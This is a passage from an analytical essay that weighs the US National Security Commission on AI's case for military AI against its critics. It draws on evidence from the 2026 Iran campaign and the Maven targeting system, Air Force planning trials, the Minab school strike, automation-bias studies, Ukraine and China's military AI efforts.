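Suchman's most interesting argument is about the fifth premise. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs because people agree on which is which and can label millions of pictures, but there is no such agreement on who is a combatant, especially when insurgents live among civilians. More data won't help if the labels are wrong. A missile can precisely hit a person who should never have been a target. Suchman estimates that only about 2% of the people killed in US drone operations were known militants. Some of the unidentified dead may have been fighters too, but her point is that their status is uncertain.

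The third objection has held up less well. Payne's models bluffed and reasoned about their opponents' beliefs, which is very different from recommending films.

Others shared her doubts about the first premise. In 2020 the Future of Life Institute and two other research groups urged the commission to say more about pandemics and other nonmilitary threats in its final report. In The Nation, Klare argued that a technology race would take money from medicine and climate policy and lead to discrimination against Chinese scholars.

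The commission replies that abstaining would not restrain anyone else. In NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work wrote that hostile states were already using AI for disinformation. NSCAI also pointed to the Blowfish A3, a Chinese drone whose maker advertises that it can carry out lethal strikes autonomously. The advertisement is weak evidence of what the drone can do, but it does show that the maker expects to find buyers.

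This is a good argument against stopping alone, and the critics are vague about what would then protect Taiwan. Suchman wants to move the money to diplomacy, social justice and environmental protection. But she also proposed agreements among many countries to slow war down, and the commission's reply doesn't rule those out. The commissioners accepted her reasoning in one case, since they thought countries would have less incentive to automate their nuclear forces if they were confident that their rivals weren't doing so. Fear of a rival can presumably drive an arms race in drones too.

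### Who stood to gain

Besides Schmidt, Jassy and Catz, the commissioners with ties to the technology industry included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; Andrew Moore, who ran AI for Google's cloud business; and Chris Darby, who headed In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology companies on behalf of US intelligence agencies. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion in total. The Pentagon had wanted a large cloud contract since before the commission existed, so there is little reason to think the commission brought it about. Still, all four companies could expect to profit from a military that depends more on software.

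Schmidt responded at a public meeting in January 2021, "We ended up with a representative team of America." That claim is hard to take seriously. A better defense is that Congress needed advice from people who had built large AI systems, and many of those people worked for these companies. The commission also published a draft and invited comments before it finished.

The commissioners' interests don't make them wrong. A hypersonic missile is too fast for a human operator, whatever the commissioners have invested in. But people with a stake in an answer may be less inclined to look for evidence against it, and agreement among fifteen people is less reassuring when many of them have similar interests. The claims that depend on the commissioners' own judgment, such as the ten-year warning and the claim about first-mover advantages, therefore most need outside checking. China's published plans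 need less because anyone can read them.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) warned that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable. Like the commission, they are committed to a position, since both belong to a group that campaigns for robot arms control. Their argument therefore deserves the same scrutiny.

### The dispute over a ban

By 2021 about 30 countries supported a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. NSCAI opposed a global treaty for three reasons.

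The first was that countries had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on how to define them, and that a loose definition could outlaw defenses navies already rely on. Campaigners can answer that the Pentagon has had a workable definition since 2012: a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. That definition covers some existing defenses, but a treaty could exempt them. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulating the rest. Governments could probably agree on a definition if they wanted to.

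Verification is harder, because a software update might let a drone that needed a person's approval on Monday attack without it on Tuesday. Inspectors would have to read the code, and no military would let them. Campaigners reply that the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system either, and many governments still value it. The commissioners suggested research on weapons that keep tamper-proof records, which inspectors could check after a suspected violation. They also thought that a pledge not to automate nuclear launches "could still be stabilizing" even if nobody could verify it. They could fairly say that countries would be much more tempted to cheat on a ban on autonomous weapons, because a drone that keeps flying through jamming is very useful, while automating a nuclear launch offers most countries little.

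The commissioners' last objection to the treaty was that Russia and China would sign it and then ignore it, so it would bind only countries that keep their word. It could also split alliances if some members joined and others did not. Campaigners usually answer with the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty made the weapon disreputable and most countries gave it up. That answer has weakened since 2025, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear an attack by Russia, which has used landmines heavily in Ukraine.

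## What war and tests since 2021 show

### Targeting in the Iran campaign

The largest test so far of AI in American targeting began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The main US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days. US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System to help run the campaign. Maven is Palantir software that combines satellite images, video and intelligence reports, and it included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Officials relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

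By official counts, US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign and about 13,000 in 38 days. Both numbers appear in most arguments about AI and speed, often as if they measured what the software did. For example, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and linked to a Washington Post article of 4 March. But the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Post as writing that Maven "suggested hundreds of targets".

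The Pentagon had announced the 1,000 two days earlier as the number of targets struck. According to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said then that the first day followed months and in some cases years of planning against these targets. So planners had probably chosen much of the list before the war, with or without AI.

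The larger number comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who gave it in May at a conference run by SCSP, Schmidt's think tank. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the operation "leveraged" Maven to strike 13,000 targets. "Leveraged" is too vague to show what Maven did, and the Pentagon declined to give examples of what the software had contributed in the war.

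The pace of the strikes is more informative. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* and U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) give the running totals that Central Command published. U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury* reports Caine's 30-day total. The daily averages below are rough because officials rounded the totals.

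| Period | Total targets struck by the end | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 2 | 1,250 | 250 |
| Days 3–13 | 6,000 | 430 |
| Days 14–30 | 11,000 | 290 |
| Days 31–38 | 13,000 | 250 |

The pace fell sharply after the first day and never recovered, although the use of Maven on classified networks rose by 89% from one month to the next. Software was probably not the limit, since a book on Maven cited by Kane and Chaudhry puts the system's capacity at 5,000 targets in a day, far more than US forces ever hit. Aircraft, crews, missiles and the supply of targets worth hitting are more likely limits. Caine credited growing air superiority with letting B-52 bombers fly over Iranian territory.

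Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, called the assault nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). But the two forces were 23 years apart and differed in many ways besides their software.

AI very likely saved the staff a lot of time. Cooper said it turned hours or days of work into seconds, DefenseScoop reported. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that the tools had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and, a page later, that they had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting "from weeks to hours". Both could be true of different steps, but he did not define when the timing starts or stops. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing the times of detection, approval and impact for comparable targets with and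 without Maven.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force ran something closer to a controlled comparison in its DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which gave people and software the same kinds of planning problems. The second trial ran for two weeks in summer 2025 at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The task was to work out how to strike given targets with given aircraft and weapons. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. By those figures, the software was about 400 times as fast per plan.

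Some of the software's plans would not have worked. The Pentagon said the software was about as accurate as people, and that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. If only 70% were valid, a tool working at that rate would produce more than 1,800 invalid plans an hour, which someone would have to find.

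In the fall, the Air Force tested AI tools from six developers against human planners from the United States, Canada and Britain. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026) lists the tasks, which included rerouting aircraft after damage to a base and defending a disabled ship. The planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable, according to Nellis Air Force Base.

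That comparison somewhat favors the software, because it sets the best machine against typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) reported more carefully that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the people did. Still, a commander would presumably use the best tool available, and the gap is too wide to dismiss easily. The trials are the best public evidence for the commission's claim that AI speeds up decisions, at least in planning. They are much weaker evidence of how the software would perform against an enemy who jams the data and moves the targets. A further trial should compare a planner using the software with the software alone, which would test Work's centaur directly.

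### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, though other counts are lower. More than 120 days later, Associated Press (2026) found there was still no final accounting of the attack.

The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard navy base, and its building had once been part of that base. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to preliminary findings that The New York Times (2026) reported in March. The Washington Post (2026) also described the probable cause as an intelligence error on the target list.

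CNN later reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two unnamed sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

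If CNN's sources are right, the software in the Minab case gave a correct warning, and people overrode it to save time. This differs from the usual fear that people will trust a machine too much. It counts against the claim that people can keep control at high speed, but it also gives some support to the commission's hope that better software could protect civilians, since a system that compared recent satellite images with the target list might have caught the mistake.

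The public evidence does not show whether Maven or Claude proposed the target, ranked it or played no part. Just Security reported that officials thought an error by an AI-assisted system was unlikely. Investigators gave Central Command a version of their report in April. A US official told CNN that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. But as of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a strike of this kind. In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon leaders intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The target's history would answer most of the open questions: who or what put it on the list, who dismissed the warnings, and how long the approving officer had to review it.

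The overall strike rate is not enough to answer that last question. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each target, and officers may have approved many of them before the war. Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision is probably true, but it doesn't show how much checking the decision involved.

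### What Congress has asked

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing carries limited weight because the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held it, rather than one of the armed services committees that oversee the Pentagon (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics center, so there was no Pentagon official to question about Minab. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still setting out what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI in targeting.

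NSCAI's main safeguard was the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. That policy largely doesn't cover Maven, because Maven recommends targets and leaves the decision to fire to people. Congress is now seeking controls on such decision-support tools, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### How easily people defer to software

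Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues measured it in a task very close to the military case. Participants playing drone operators saw a rapid series of aerial images with symbols marking allies and enemies, then had to remember which symbol went with one of the images and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion that the researchers had generated at random.

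When the robot disagreed with them, people changed their minds more than half the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong and had shown them pictures of what such strikes do to civilians.

The participants were not trained targeting officers, and the task was deliberately hard. It is also reasonable to defer to a system that is usually right, as Maven may be. But the experiment shows that a person in the loop is a weak safeguard when that person is unsure and has no independent way to check the system's advice.

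Training may help, although a little could make things worse. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with slightly more knowledge relied on it too heavily, and this overreliance leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

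This should worry the Pentagon. Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site, had more than 1.2 million users and that more than 30,000 people had received training through it, about one user in forty. Many of the staff are forming their habits with AI there, although it is not the system that picks targets.

Stanley answers that people and machines both make mistakes and should check each other, but this only works if the person has time to check. The next tools may leave less time. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one meant to speed up target selection further. A useful trial would show trained officers targets at different speeds, with a known share of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they catch.

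### What speed achieved in Iran and Ukraine

Caine said the Iran campaign aimed to end the country's ability to project offensive power beyond its borders, according to The Washington Times (2026). The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Central Command counted more than 90 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed in the first 13 days.

The political results were much less impressive. Iran struck back with drones and missiles, some of them aimed at commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, as Stanley acknowledged. More than three months into the war, a moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations described the situation as something resembling a ceasefire, under continual test. American and Iranian officials met in Switzerland in June, but US forces were still launching strikes in July, according to Cohen. Amnesty International USA (2026) reported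 that the Iranian state had also intensified its repression at home.

Supporters of the commission could fairly answer that no targeting system can make a government sign an agreement, and that a slower campaign would hardly have done better. But that answer only supports the claim that fast targeting is one useful ability among many, which is weaker than the claim that speed wins wars. Iran is also an easy case, because the United States would have controlled the air without Maven.

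Ukraine is a harder test, because both armies find and hit targets quickly. Early in the war, Ukrainian gunners used software called GIS Arta to assign each target to a suitable gun, which reportedly cut the process from about 20 minutes to about one. In early 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense research institute, estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Yet Russia captured only about 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025, and Ukraine won back very little.

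Fast targeting helps explain why the front moved slowly. Drones watch a strip several miles deep on each side of the line, so vehicles that gather for an attack come under fire within minutes. Attackers therefore move forward in groups of two or three, often on foot. Such small groups may get through, but they cannot easily hold ground or exploit a gap. When both sides can target quickly, dug-in troops have the advantage.

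Both sides also adapt. Watling and Reynolds found that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, largely because of jamming, weather and the skill of the crews. The lock-on software that Grant described helps with jamming, but so do fiber-optic cables, which don't use AI.

Holding a front almost still against a much larger enemy is a considerable achievement for Ukraine. Schmidt and Grant are right that drones and autonomy let it do so with fewer soldiers. But numbers mattered at least as much as speed. Stanley himself drew this lesson from Ukraine, which makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. He told Congress that "cheap mass, combined with rapid iteration" was becoming the defining feature of modern conflict. Rapid iteration here means fixing designs over days or weeks, not making decisions in seconds. His view is hard to reconcile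 with the commission's claim that advantage depends less and less on the size of a force and its stock of arms.

Neither war has been a fight between two forces that both rely on AI to run the battle, which is the commission's central scenario. Iran had nothing comparable to Maven. In Ukraine, both armies use AI for particular jobs, such as guiding a drone or sorting video, while people still direct the fighting. Exercises could come closer to testing the commission's scenario if two well-equipped forces fought repeatedly with the same weapons and only one had fast software. Researchers could also compare Ukrainian brigades that received the same targeting tools at different times, measuring casualties and territory gained or lost instead of targets hit.

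### China halfway through the forecast

NSCAI warned in 2021 that the United States could lose its technical edge within ten years. Just over halfway through that period, public evidence suggests that the United States still leads in military use of AI, though by less than it would like.

In its annual report on China's military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon wrote that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones. The best Chinese models are still some months behind, and American companies have much more computing power. Even a temporary American lead matters, because the Pentagon also judged that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

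China's military is buying AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 2,857 AI-related Chinese defense contract notices from 2023 and 2024, and found many civilian companies and universities among the suppliers. In October 2025, Reuters reported that researchers in Xi'an had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Like the DASH figures, this result concerns planning and comes from people who wanted the software to succeed. Contracts and demonstrations are also poor evidence of what units can do in the field.

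Chinese officers and defense scholars are often less confident about military AI than Americans expect. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick, reviews dozens of their journal articles. The writers complained of poor data, weak networks and sensors, and too little testing, and they worried about whether commanders could trust AI. The Chinese military press has also long criticized the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. AI might help such officers, or they might use it to avoid responsibility. The writers may exaggerate these weaknesses to win money for their programs, as people do in Washington. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have had little chance to learn how serious the weaknesses are.

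American officials tend to choose comparisons that support spending. Stanley told Congress that the Chinese state had invested $150–300 billion in energy and computing for AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. Yet in the same statement he put private American spending on AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025 alone. Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, warned in January that China was reorganizing its forces around "intelligentized warfare". According to The Washington Times (2026), the company also urged the United States to use its "first-mover advantage", which implies that it thinks the Americans are ahead.

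The United States leads mostly in software and experience. Maven has more than 50,000 users and has been used in a war. Other projects are going less well. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for demonstrating the main projects in its new AI strategy. China's strength is manufacturing, and its companies make most of the world's small commercial drones. If Stanley is right about the value of cheap weapons in large numbers, this manufacturing capacity may matter more in a long war over Taiwan than a few months' lead in language models.
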